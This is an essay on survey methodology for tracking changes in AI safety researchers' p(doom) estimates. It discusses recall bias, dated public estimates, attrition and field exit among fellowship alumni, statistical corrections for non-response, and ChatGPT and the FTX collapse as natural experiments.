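"What convinced you?" is a more popular question than "What was your p(doom) before?" Apart Research surveyed about 70 people in detail on their views of arguments for AI risk. A commenter on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summed up the survey as "what converted you". If the survey used similar words, it prompted people to tell a conversion story. Asking first whether they had become more worried, less worried or neither would be more neutral.

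People are also poor at identifying what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Most of the people he helped soon thought of using a weight to turn a cord into a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Before swinging the cord, Maier had given some people a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

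Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments by looking for a plausible cause, much as they would explain a stranger's. Their explanations will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A book about AI risk is both, so people persuaded by one will probably say so. A gradual shift caused by lunches with worried colleagues is harder to notice, and a salary is a less flattering explanation than an argument. A survey of this kind is therefore likely to overstate the influence of books and talks and understate the workplace's. However, Maier's volunteers were solving a puzzle, and someone who spent months deciding whether to change careers has had more opportunity to observe her own reasoning.

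Asking safety researchers what convinced them leaves out people who read the same book and weren't convinced, even if every answer is accurate. If 40 of 70 researchers say one book convinced them, it may have persuaded half its readers or one in a thousand.

Accounts that people write at the time avoid some of these problems. In 2024 a participant partway through one of BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses reported on a blog that, after three sessions, their p(doom) had risen from 10% to 50%. They were struck by how inevitable escalation seemed in an exercise about the sudden release of an AI agent with human-level abilities. They went no higher because current language models seemed friendly and some companies were working hard on safety. The post doesn't define doom or give a deadline, and the participant may have recalled the 10% from memory.

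The participant had already quit their job hoping to work in AI safety, so they decided to move towards the field before they developed most of their worry. A survey at the start of the course would have recorded a baseline of 10%, while a later survey of job applicants would have recorded a baseline of 50%. If asked in ten years, the same person might say that the course converted them, or that they had obviously been worried all along because they had quit their job.

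One such account can't show what usually happens, since a participant whose estimate hadn't moved would have had little to post about.

### Checking recollections against a recorded baseline

Researchers could measure how well people remember their p(doom) by asking those who already have one on record. The Forecasting Research Institute has individual forecasts of AI-caused extinction from the 169 people who entered its 2022 tournament. It could ask them for their current estimate and for the one they gave at the start, without letting them look it up. Asking for the current estimate first might pull the recollection towards it, so the institute should randomise the order. It could then fit

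recalled estimate = a + b × recorded estimate + d × current estimate

With perfect memory, b would be 1 and both a and d would be 0. A large d would mean that people work backwards from their present view. To test Ross's account, the institute could also ask respondents how they think estimates usually change as people learn more about AI risk. If those who expect a rise recall lower starting estimates than those on record, they are using their theory of change to fill gaps in their memory.

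A hundred participants would be enough to detect a moderate bias. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average error could be estimated to within about 3 points.

Holmberg and Holmes recommended this kind of test in 1994, suggesting that large panel surveys add a few questions about people's earlier answers. They also thought researchers might use people's current views to correct biased memories. For p(doom), the fitted equation could roughly correct the recollections of members who have no recorded baseline. But the German COVID study suggests that groups with opposing views err in opposite directions, so a correction based mostly on superforecasters could make safety researchers' recollections less accurate. The institute would need to estimate the equation separately for people who work on AI safety, and few of the 169 do. Errors also probably grow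 with time, and many members joined long before 2022.

The record is also an imperfect standard. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time. Someone could therefore remember her view correctly and still give an answer that doesn't match the record. This noise makes b smaller.

Warnings and small rewards probably won't improve people's memories much. In a second experiment, with 3,105 people, Sprengholz and colleagues warned some that such memories are often biased, and gave others a better chance in a €100 prize draw if they remembered accurately. Neither made a significant difference. In a third experiment, with 906 vaccinated people, half could win €25, and their chance of winning rose the closer their answer was to the record. This reduced the upward bias in recalled infection risk by about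 a quarter.

In *Learning from the past?* (2023), the same team took the effect of the larger payment as evidence that people were not simply forgetting. As a comparison, they had also asked people to recall what time of day they took the earlier survey, and found no significant benefit from payment. This comparison is not fully convincing, because people may have kept no memory of the time of day for payment to help them recall. For surveys of past p(doom), the main result suggests that paying people well for accuracy should help somewhat, but most of the bias may remain.

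Researchers also cannot rely on people's confidence to identify accurate memories. In Schwarz and Sudman's collection, Michael Ross and Roger Buehler report a study in which students described an event that they and someone else remembered differently. The students considered their own version more accurate, vivid and coherent, but outsiders who read both versions saw no such difference.

It would be more useful to ask members to search their old emails, messages and application essays before answering. Many won't find a number, but a dated sentence such as "I think this is unlikely to matter in my lifetime" would be better evidence than a confident memory.

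### Estimates with a date attached

Public statements don't depend on memory. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, has given at least two dated estimates. So has Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The course participant's post provides a third case.

| Person and date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline and conditions | Source |
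|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI that seeks power | By 2070, no conditions | *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Over 10% | The same | The same | Note added to the report's abstract |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation | None | Interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show* |
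| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None | Interview at an Axios event |
| Course participant, before the 2024 course | 10% | "Doom", undefined | None | Own blog |
| Course participant, after three sessions | 50% | "Doom", undefined | None | The same blog post |

Carlsmith's two estimates are the most comparable, because he kept the outcome and the deadline the same. His estimate at least doubled in 13 months, but this may not have required a large change of mind. He had reached his first estimate of 5% by multiplying six probabilities, five of which were between 40% and 80%. Raising each of those five by 15% (from 40% to 46%, for example) would double the product.

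Amodei's two estimates can't safely be compared, because he described the outcome differently each time and may have meant different things. The later figure, 25%, lies within his earlier range, which suggests that his estimate held steady. But someone looking for a rise could compare it with the middle of that range, 17.5%, and report an increase of 7.5 percentage points.

Both men had joined the field well before their first estimates in the table. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, in 2016. Their statements are therefore evidence of change, or the lack of it, among established members. Only the course participant gave an estimate from before joining the field, and there is no record here of whether that person ever found a job in it.

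### A protocol for coding public statements

With only a few cases, a researcher could choose people whose estimates support the conclusion she prefers. To prevent this, she should fix the list of people before looking for any estimates, for example by including everyone who worked at certain organisations or published on AI safety in a given year. She should search for the same amount of time for each person, using the same search terms and the same kinds of source, such as personal websites, forum posts and interview transcripts. If she finds no estimate for someone, she should keep that person in the dataset and record the estimate as missing. She should also save archived copies of her sources, since authors revise their pages, as Carlsmith did.

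Two coders should code each statement independently. The record for each should include the date of the statement, the number, the outcome, the deadline and any conditions, as well as whether someone had asked for the number, who the audience was, and whether the person already worked on AI safety. A remark such as "I used to be at 10%" belongs in a separate category, because it is a recollection even if it appears in an old interview. Where possible, a third person should remove names and dates before coding, so that coders who expect a rise can't read one into ambiguous statements.

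Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders assign the same outcome to 85% of the statements and would have agreed on 40% by chance, κ is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. A much lower value would suggest that the statements are too vague to code or that the categories need clearer definitions.

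The coders should never combine estimates of different outcomes. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published several estimates in one post, *My views on "doom"*. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. Anyone who compared the 20% with a broader estimate from a later post could report a large rise in his p(doom) even if he hadn't changed his mind. Christiano also warned that the numbers he gives vary from day to day, usually without new evidence.

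Coders risk error if they calculate an estimate that nobody gave. In the online discussion of the 2026 Summit survey, a reader asked an AI safety researcher for the probability of human extinction within ten years. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who gave a 25% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, but that isn't the probability of extinction within ten years, because the colleague had counted extinction at any time in the 300 years after a takeover. The coders should record 35% for takeover within ten years and leave the extinction estimate blank.

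A strict protocol will leave few pairs of estimates to compare. A reader who kept a database of published estimates commented on *Existential risk from AI survey results* that the figures in Bensinger's 2021 survey seemed notably higher than those of Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord. The reader also warned that most of the estimates weren't directly comparable. Carlsmith had considered only one type of scenario before 2070, and Ord had focused on the next hundred years.

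### Who gives a second estimate

Even perfectly coded statements give a distorted picture of change, because people have more reason to publish a new estimate when they have changed their minds. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 12 raise their p(doom) by 20 points, 8 lower it by 20 points and 80 don't change. The true average change is a rise of 0.8 points. If half of those who changed publish a second estimate, but only 5% of the others do, the record will contain six rises, four falls and four unchanged estimates. In that record, 71% of researchers changed their minds instead of 20%, and the average change is a rise of 2.9 points. The distortion would be worse if journalists took more interest in people who had become more afraid.

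Carlsmith chose to publish the update in his note. Amodei gave his estimates in interviews, where the host can ask for a number whether or not it has changed. Interview answers should therefore be less prone to this bias, and researchers should analyse them separately from announcements. But interviewers mostly question prominent people, and a chief executive's views may have developed differently from those of a junior researcher.

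Speakers also adapt their estimates to their audience. Someone who wants legislators to act may choose a number high enough to alarm them but low enough to sound sensible, and speak more freely to other researchers. If a person moves from forum posts to television interviews as she becomes better known, her public estimate may change even though her private one doesn't. Comparing only statements made to similar audiences would help but would shrink the dataset again.

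The biggest gap in the record is from before people join the field, because nobody interviews students about AI risk on the chance that they will later work on it. Those who did write about it before joining were usually already interested, so their statements may come too late to serve as baselines. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus may be the best source of earlier estimates, because they store each user's dated predictions on questions with fixed wording, some of them about AI catastrophes. With users' permission, researchers could find those who later joined the field and compare them with users who had made similar forecasts at the time but never joined. People who forecast for fun are an unusual group, but they recorded their predictions without knowing what they would later believe.

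## Telling people who left the field from people who left the survey

However researchers obtain a baseline, they need a later estimate from the same person, and the people who are hardest to reach again may be those who changed their minds most. A member who comes to see AI risk as low has less reason to stay in the field or answer its surveys. If she does neither, the panel misses the kind of change it was built to detect. Members who despair may also drop out, which would bias the results in the other direction.

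Suppose 100 panel members all start with a risk estimate of 30%. Ten decide the danger is small, move to 5% and stop answering, while the other 90 stay at 30%. The true average falls by 2.5 points, but the panel records no change. If the ten had moved to 90% instead, the true average would have risen by 6 points, and the panel would still record no change. People who start at 30% have more room to move up than down, so a few despairing members can outweigh a larger number of reassured ones.

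### Four combinations

Attrition means that panel members stop answering the survey, whatever the reason. Field exit means that they stop working on AI safety, and either can happen without the other.

| | Still answers | No longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the field | The panel measures the person's change directly | The person may be busy, bored with surveys or in despair, and the later estimate is missing |
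| Left the field | The panel shows what this leaver now thinks | Public records may show the new job, but the later estimate is missing |

A survey that drops people once they change jobs throws away the only direct evidence of whether leavers' estimates fell.

People can leave the field without changing their minds. Within five months of finishing an extended fellowship that began in spring 2024, 61% of one small MATS cohort were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had not found a job. If those without work took ordinary software engineering jobs, they would count as having left the field even if they were as worried about AI risk as before.

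The evidence on despair is thin. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Hazell, 2026) cites a survey in which 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, the respondents were about 80 self-selected people, some of whom worked on animal welfare and other causes. Hopelessness may also come more from insecure jobs than from a high p(doom). A commenter on Hazell's post cited research in which 51% of early-career academics had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns.

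*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* also describes a newcomer who was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out within a summer, moved back towards a conventional career and dropped some existing AI safety work. The newcomer had trouble separating work from private life, in a place where colleagues and housemates talked about AI all day. If a panel study lost touch with such a person, researchers could easily assume that the person had become less worried about AI risk rather than exhausted.

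### The MATS alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently.

The other 85 alumni could all have left the field or all have stayed. These two extremes give worst-case bounds, which require no assumption about why people didn't reply:

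lowest share = response rate × share among respondents = 0.46 × 78% ≈ 36%

highest share = lowest share + non-response rate = 36% + 54% = 90%

The share of alumni still in the field could therefore have been anywhere from 36% to 90%. The true share is unlikely to be at either end, but the replies don't show where in the range it falls.

Late replies can hint at what non-respondents are doing, since people who need several reminders may resemble those who never answer. Three alumni of these programmes told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them first replied in September 2024, too late to be counted in the published figure of 1.4%. MATS mentioned both cases but didn't add them to the percentage, because several other alumni had also replied late. If MATS published all the late replies together, readers could see whether late respondents were more likely to have left safety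 work.

The survey results include no risk estimates. Suppose MATS had asked for p(doom) and the 72 respondents had averaged 30%. The missing alumni could average anything from 0% to 100%, so the average for all alumni could be anywhere from 14% to 68%. If everyone had averaged 25% on their application forms, the change since then could be anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 43. The width of this range equals the non-response rate, whatever the respondents said. To narrow it to 10 points, MATS would need replies from 90% of its alumni.

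Researchers can tighten the bounds by assuming a limit on how much people's estimates change. Suppose the respondents' average rose by 6 points, and the missing alumni's average moved by no more than 20 points either way. The average change for all alumni would then lie between a fall of 8 points and a rise of 14, so its direction would still be unknown.

A second MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, mostly from later cohorts. The share of respondents working at AI safety organisations is 83–100% in the breakdown by cohort, but 50–80% or more in the accompanying text. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as closer to an upper bound on its impact.

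### Public profiles of 647 fellows

Researchers can look up where people work instead of relying on survey replies. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analysed 647 public profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI, which trains researchers in AI governance. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. MATS reports the same figure for its own alumni, but the two figures are not fully independent because a third of Clay's profiles come from MATS.

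Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements, and described the result as directional. The definition could matter a good deal, because he estimated that about 30 of the fellows worked at frontier AI companies outside explicit safety teams, and reclassifying them would change the share by 4.5 points. Some of the profiles belong to current fellows, who are in the field by definition. Another 72 people had gone on to a further fellowship, so some of those counted as still in the field may have held posts lasting only a few months.

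The dataset also misses people, because it covers only fellows who list their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has become a banker, or who now thinks the field is mistaken, has less reason to list it. If the profiles covered two-thirds of all fellows, the true share could be anywhere from 53% to 87%. That range is still wide, though narrower than the one from the alumni survey.

Profiles also don't record beliefs, but they can show whether someone belongs in the top or bottom row of the table above, which a panel can't do for people who stop answering. A researcher with both kinds of data could at least report how many of the missing panel members had left the field.

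### How long people stay in effective altruism

Effective altruists have studied their community's drop-out rates for longer. In August 2020, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours collected six estimates in *More empirical data on value drift*. He counted people as having dropped out if they had stopped engaging with the community and no longer did work that it considers high-impact.

| Group | Method | Period | Dropped out |
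|---|---|---|---|
| 38 acquaintances of one member | Personal knowledge of whether they kept up their level of commitment | 5 years | 44% of the more committed, 64% of the less committed |
| 17 early staff and volunteers at the Centre for Effective Altruism | Personal knowledge | 2011–2020 | 18% |
| 69 people on the list for a 2014 retreat | Colleagues checked each name | 2014–2020 | 14% |
| Respondents to the Effective Altruism Survey | Compared the number of respondents in 2014 with the number in 2018 who had joined by 2014 | 2014–2018 | 40% |
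| About 27 people who made major career changes | 80,000 Hours' own knowledge | About 2 years | 0% |
| Members who had pledged to give away part of their income | The pledge organisation's rough estimate in 2014 | 5% a year | 23% over 5 years |

The first row overstates departures because it includes people who merely became less committed. Todd estimated that only about two of the 16 most committed acquaintances had left entirely. The survey comparison can't distinguish people who left the movement from people who ignored its survey, and neither can Wildeford's matching of email addresses. The retreat list is the best of these sources because its names were fixed in advance and someone then looked for every person on it. Even on that list, 20% of non-speakers dropped out, compared with one of the 24 speakers.

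The Centre for Effective Altruism later measured how poorly a missing survey response indicates that someone has left the field. CEA (2021) looked at 129 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked for an effective altruism organisation. Only 29% were among the respondents to that year's Effective Altruism Survey who had agreed to share their data. When CEA also counted event attendance, forum reading, donations and courses, the share with any sign of activity rose to 70%.

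CEA then looked up the other 39 by hand. Twenty-nine were still involved, three had never been employees, one could not be found, and six seemed to have left. Someone who treated silence as exit would have concluded that 30% had left within about a year, when the figure was closer to 5%. The 5% could be a little low, because a person who had quit her job but still read the forum would have counted as retained.

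Todd's overall estimates of the share of people who become less involved over five years range from 10% for highly engaged members with friends in the movement to 40% for people who have taken a giving pledge but do little else. *Retention in EA* converts his five-year rates of 10%, 20% and 30% into expected stays of about 45, 22 and 14 years. This assumes that people leave at a constant rate, but Todd expects the rate to fall the longer someone has been involved. He also warned that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal.

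If AI safety loses people at similar rates, retention selection is probably modest. If 20% leave and stayers and leavers differ by 12 points at baseline, the selection effect is 2.4 points, and even a 30-point difference would make it only 6. But the rates don't measure how much leavers' estimates changed after baseline.

### Weighting by predicted response

The most common correction gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who stopped answering. A researcher uses baseline data, such as age, employer and first p(doom), to predict each person's chance of answering again, then weights each answer by one divided by that chance. If people whose first p(doom) was low are half as likely as others to answer again, each of their answers counts twice as much.

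Weighting assumes that respondents and nonrespondents with the same recorded characteristics have the same average p(doom) now. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", although people's chances of answering can differ in any way the records can explain. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, doubt that demographic characteristics alone are enough to satisfy the condition.

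Weighting fails when people stop answering because they changed their minds and the survey never recorded the change. Suppose 200 members have the same job, age and baseline estimate of 30%. Half lower their estimate to 10% and the rest don't change, so the true average is now 20%. If 80% of the unchanged members answer the next survey but only 20% of those who changed do, the respondents average 26%. Because all the members looked alike at baseline, they have the same predicted chance of answering and get the same weight. The weighted average is therefore still 26%, and the measured fall is 4 points instead of 10.

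Public profiles would reduce the bias a little. Suppose 60 of the people who became less worried left the field, along with 10 of the others. Weighting leavers and stayers separately lowers the estimate to 24.5%, because leavers now count in proportion to their true number. The estimate stays above 20% because, within each group, people who became less worried still answer less often. Profiles would remove all of the bias only if leaving the field fully explained why people with different views answered at different rates.

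If every panel member who became less worried stopped answering, weighting could not correct for their absence, because no one like them would remain in the sample to be weighted.

### Fresh samples from the same population

A refreshment sample is a new random sample given the questionnaire at the same time as a later wave of the panel. If everyone in it answers, it shows what the whole population thinks at that date, including people like those who dropped out. Subtracting the full panel's first-wave average from the refreshment sample's average gives the population's average change, regardless of why panel members dropped out.

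Working out who changed is harder. Suppose each person is either worried or not in each of two waves, and either answers the second wave or doesn't. That makes eight combinations. Deng and colleagues explain that the panel and the refreshment sample together provide only seven constraints on the eight frequencies, so the researcher has to add an assumption. Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, expect the results to be uninformative without one.

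The usual assumption is that a person's first-wave and second-wave views each affect the log-odds of answering, with no interaction between them. This is weaker than assuming answers are missing at random, because it allows dropout to depend on people's current views. In 500 simulations by Deng and colleagues where attrition worked this way, the 95% interval for the basic level of second-wave answers contained the true value 98% of the time, while the interval from a model that assumed missing at random never contained it.

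For p(doom), the assumption allows people who stopped worrying to answer unusually rarely, but only if people who started worrying answer unusually often. It is false if both groups tend to drop out. When Deng and colleagues simulated data that violated the assumption, the model overestimated how strongly first answers predicted second ones (0.99 instead of 0.70). In a study of AI safety, that error would make members' views look more stable than they are. Franguridi and Kosenkova (2024) consider the existing assumptions implausible or the methods hard to use. In *Closed-form estimation and inference for panels with attrition and refreshment samples*, they propose an alternative that needs less computation but still relies on assumptions about how people drop out.

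The new sample must also come from the same population as the panel. A fresh survey of today's AI safety researchers would include newcomers and miss everyone who had left, so its results would reflect changes in membership as well as changes of mind. The commenter on Hazell's post could not find a real census of the workforce to sample from. A fellowship could solve this by listing everyone in a cohort, surveying a random half at the start and leaving the other half for later. But if people who have lost interest in AI safety ignore every survey on the subject, their answers will be missing from both halves. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods do not account for non-response in the refreshment sample.

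The comparison also assumes that earlier waves haven't changed how panel members answer. In *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, Okubo (2026) works out what researchers can learn if repeated questioning may alter answers and people may drop out for any reason. If 80% of the panel remains and views follow a bell curve, researchers can only narrow the average effect of repeated questioning to a range 0.70 standard deviations wide. With the 24-point standard deviation of the Summit on Existential Security, that range would be about 17 percentage points wide.

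### Paying leavers and pursuing a few non-respondents

Researchers could pay people to take a two-minute exit survey, which would need little more than the panel's usual p(doom) question and a question about their main reason for leaving. The results would represent all leavers only if those who responded had similar views to those who declined. But someone who left for a better salary may be more willing to reply than someone who left in anger or exhaustion.

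Payments can also change who stays in a panel. In a poll of American voters before the 2008 election, the organisers offered larger payments to people who had been slow to respond. Deng and colleagues estimate that 78% of those who missed the third wave were interested in the campaign, compared with about 65% of those who completed every wave. They suspect that the extra money kept uninterested people in the panel, since one would normally expect people who care about politics to keep answering a political survey. Paying only the reluctant members of an AI safety panel could likewise reverse the direction of its bias, so the organisers should record who received which offer, and preferably assign the larger payments at random.

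It would be better to choose a few non-respondents at random and pursue them hard, with phone calls, messages from friends and larger payments. Their average can then stand in for all the non-respondents:

overall average = response rate × respondents' average + non-response rate × followed-up average

Suppose MATS had drawn 30 of its 85 missing alumni at random and got answers from 27. If the original respondents averaged 30% and these 27 averaged 18%, the estimate for all alumni would be 0.46 × 30% + 0.54 × 18%, or about 23.5%. If estimates varied as much as those at the Summit, the margin of error would be about 4 points. This assumes that the three people who never answered resemble the 27 who did. Without that assumption, the worst-case bounds would be about 23% to 28%, before allowing for sampling error. Without any follow-up, they would be 14% to 68%.

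Sending another reminder to all 85 might bring in 40 answers for less effort, but those 40 would be self-selected, and the bounds would still be 29 points wide. By the same logic, Todd's ideal study of drop-out would fix a list of people in advance, record whatever might predict their leaving, and search hard for every one of them five years later.

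## ChatGPT and the FTX collapse as natural experiments

Following up with non-respondents works only if someone surveyed them before their views changed. If nobody did, researchers can look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one possible cause but not the others.

If an event changed who works on AI safety without giving members reason to change their views, any jump in the field's average risk estimate would come from changes in membership. If the event also pushed people out regardless of their views, their later estimates would show how staying in the field affects people's views. An event that changed the evidence about AI but not the field's membership would test whether news affects members and outsiders equally, as estimates of excess change usually assume.

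November 2022 produced a candidate for each. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

### A year of news about AI

ChatGPT was evidence that AI was progressing faster than expected. In the summer of 2022, AI researchers expected machines to need years before they could write a good high-school history essay, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 managed it within months. ChatGPT also made AI safety much better known and drew in newcomers, who may have held different views from earlier entrants. If the field's average risk estimate moved in 2023, either the new evidence or the newcomers could be the reason.

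For researchers outside the field, two AI Impacts surveys fall on either side of the release. The first ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and the second from 5 to 24 October 2023. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of the same | 2029 | 2027 |
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |
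| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 68% | 70% |

The researchers' 50% date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this was a real response to progress or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The new date was 24 years away, which is within that range, but the earlier dates were 45 years away in 2016 and 37 in 2022, so these researchers had not been following that habit.

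Forecasts of narrower milestones are some evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by about six years, and the wait for good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by five. The wait for a robot that folds laundry fell by only 0.7 years, and the wait for one that assembles any Lego set rose slightly. The surveys were over a year apart, so each wait should shrink by about a year even if nobody changes their forecast. Researchers therefore seem to have revised their forecasts about language much more than those about laundry and Lego, as one would expect after the release of a language model. The pattern has exceptions, such as the 3.5-year fall in the wait for a two-legged robot that outruns the fastest humans.

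Estimates of catastrophe did not rise with the shorter timelines. The median stayed at 5%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Respondents answered on the assumption that machines will outperform humans at some point, so an earlier date need not change their answer. Two widely signed letters about AI risk also appeared in the same months, along with the first steps towards regulation, which may have reassured some people. The two surveys measure the combined effect of all this news and can't isolate ChatGPT's.

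Some of the fall could also come from the quarter of 2022 respondents who didn't answer the question about extremely bad outcomes. If only about 7% of them would have put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more, the 2022 share would also have been 38%. It is hard to believe that the people who stopped early were that unconcerned, so they probably don't account for the whole fall.

### What the check on the sample leaves open

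The 2023 survey covered more venues, but this can't explain a 13-year shift in the dates. Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, with the rest. The two groups' 50% dates for machines outperforming humans at every task differed by about three months, and their dates for most of the narrower milestones differed by less than half a year.

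However, the published comparison covers only dates. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues wrote more cautiously that opinions were similar "where we checked". Authors at the new venues might expect the same dates but be less worried about catastrophe, which would lower the 2023 mean. The anonymised data are public, so someone could test this if the files record where people published.

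The check also compares people within a single year, so it can't show that the NeurIPS and ICML authors who answered in 2023 resembled those who answered in 2022.

The 2023 respondents had published in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have drawn many newcomers into the sample. Anyone it attracted to AI research would first appear in the 2024 round or later. For published researchers, its release is therefore fairly close to the second kind of event, which changes the evidence but not the group's membership.

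We lack the same pair of surveys for AI safety researchers. If their average p(doom) had stayed the same between the two dates, subtracting the outsiders' 5-point fall would give 5 points of excess change, even though the researchers had not become more worried. We could not tell from the subtraction whether working in the field had kept their estimates up or whether the outsiders' mean fell because of a change in who answered.

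### Lost money and lost trust

The collapse of FTX gave people very little new information about AI, but it removed one of effective altruism's largest sources of money and damaged trust in the movement's leaders. It is therefore a better candidate than the release of ChatGPT for an event that changed the movement's membership without changing individual members' estimates of AI risk.

The Effective Altruism Survey was already open when FTX collapsed. According to *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (Moss and Sleegers, 2022), it opened on 31 October, and the organisers moved its closing date from 1 December to the end of the year. In December they added questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that respondents' satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being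 at the start of November. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves publicly with the movement. The crisis gave 58% concerns about its central organisations but only 25% concerns about its principles.

A year later, 398 people answered a follow-up survey, which Moss, Elsey and Sleegers describe in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (2024). Average satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Compared with the year before, 39% said they had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. Only 4% had stopped working on effective altruism projects altogether, but people who had left completely were unlikely to answer.

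In the follow-up, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. An AI safety researcher who did this might skip the next survey without having changed jobs or lowered her p(doom).

Moss, Elsey and Sleegers could match some respondents to their 2022 answers, probably about 50 people, judging by the margin of error. Their satisfaction had fallen by 0.41 points. These returning respondents were unusually satisfied to begin with, at 7.4 in 2022, well above that year's average. They also remembered their 2022 rating as 6.9, half a point too low. That error is about as large as the drop that people had reported from memory in December 2022. The survey team suggests that respondents may instead have been recalling a low point some weeks after the collapse, when more details had come out.

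FTX was not the main complaint by then either. Among those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one, while 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future. People who left for the second reason did so because of their views on priorities, which is ordinary retention selection. A study that attributed every 2023 departure to FTX would wrongly treat these departures as the effect of an outside shock.

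### Departures by cause

The follow-up does not break down changes in engagement by which causes people prioritize, but the December 2022 survey does so for attitudes. People who gave more priority to long-term causes, including AI, had fewer concerns after the crisis, were more likely to think the community had responded well, and were less likely to distance themselves from it. However, Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between groups in how far satisfaction had fallen.

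Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* found the same tendency in people's plans. Respondents who more strongly favoured long-term causes over others thought they were more likely to still be involved in three years (correlation 0.29). If people acted on those plans, the movement's average concern about AI would rise without anyone changing their mind. But some respondents answered before the collapse, and the link may have existed even earlier.

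Lost trust would drive out members who were less worried about AI, but lost funding would probably drive out some of the most worried. FTX's main charitable fund paid largely for work on the long-term future, so the people who lost grants were often those who cared most about AI. A survey that recorded only the movement's average level of worry about AI could show no change even if both effects were large.

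Both may also have been small. In *EA Survey 2022*, only 5% of respondents thought they would probably leave within three years. If 5% of members left, and their average p(doom) had been 15 points lower than that of the members who stayed, the overall average would rise by 0.75 points, which is too little for any existing survey to detect.

### Following people who lost their funding

It would be more informative to follow individuals. Difference-in-differences is a method that compares how much two groups changed when an event hit only one of them. Here the first group would be AI safety researchers who depended on FTX money in November 2022, and the second would be similar researchers with other funders. If F and G are the two groups' average p(doom), then

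effect of losing FTX funding = (F after − F before) − (G after − G before)

Suppose the FTX-funded group and the others both gave an average risk estimate of 25% before the collapse. Two years later, the FTX-funded group averages 27% and the others 30%. The first group rose by 2 points and the second by 5, so the effect of losing funding is −3 points. If 40% of the first group had left the field by then, compared with 10% of the second, the lost funding caused an extra 30% of the first group to leave. Dividing −3 by 0.3 gives −10, which suggests that leaving lowered the estimates of people who left because of the lost funding by 10 points compared with staying.

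This would measure the field's effect on people better than the excess change among those who stay, because the extra leavers left for lack of money and not because their worry had faded. The measure depends on several assumptions.

The first assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without the collapse. It could easily fail, because FTX's fund had started making grants only that year and its grantees may have been newer to the field. At the Harvard talk, people who knew little about the arguments changed their estimates most. ChatGPT came out 19 days after the bankruptcy, and if it raised newer researchers' estimates more than others', the extra rise would hide some of the fall caused by leaving. Researchers could check for different trends if they had two estimates from each person before November 2022. Also,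 if the assumption holds in percentage points, it generally won't hold in log-odds.

The comparison group also needs to be unaffected by the event. But researchers with other funders soon had to compete with former FTX grantees for the remaining money, and some probably left the field as a result. That would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

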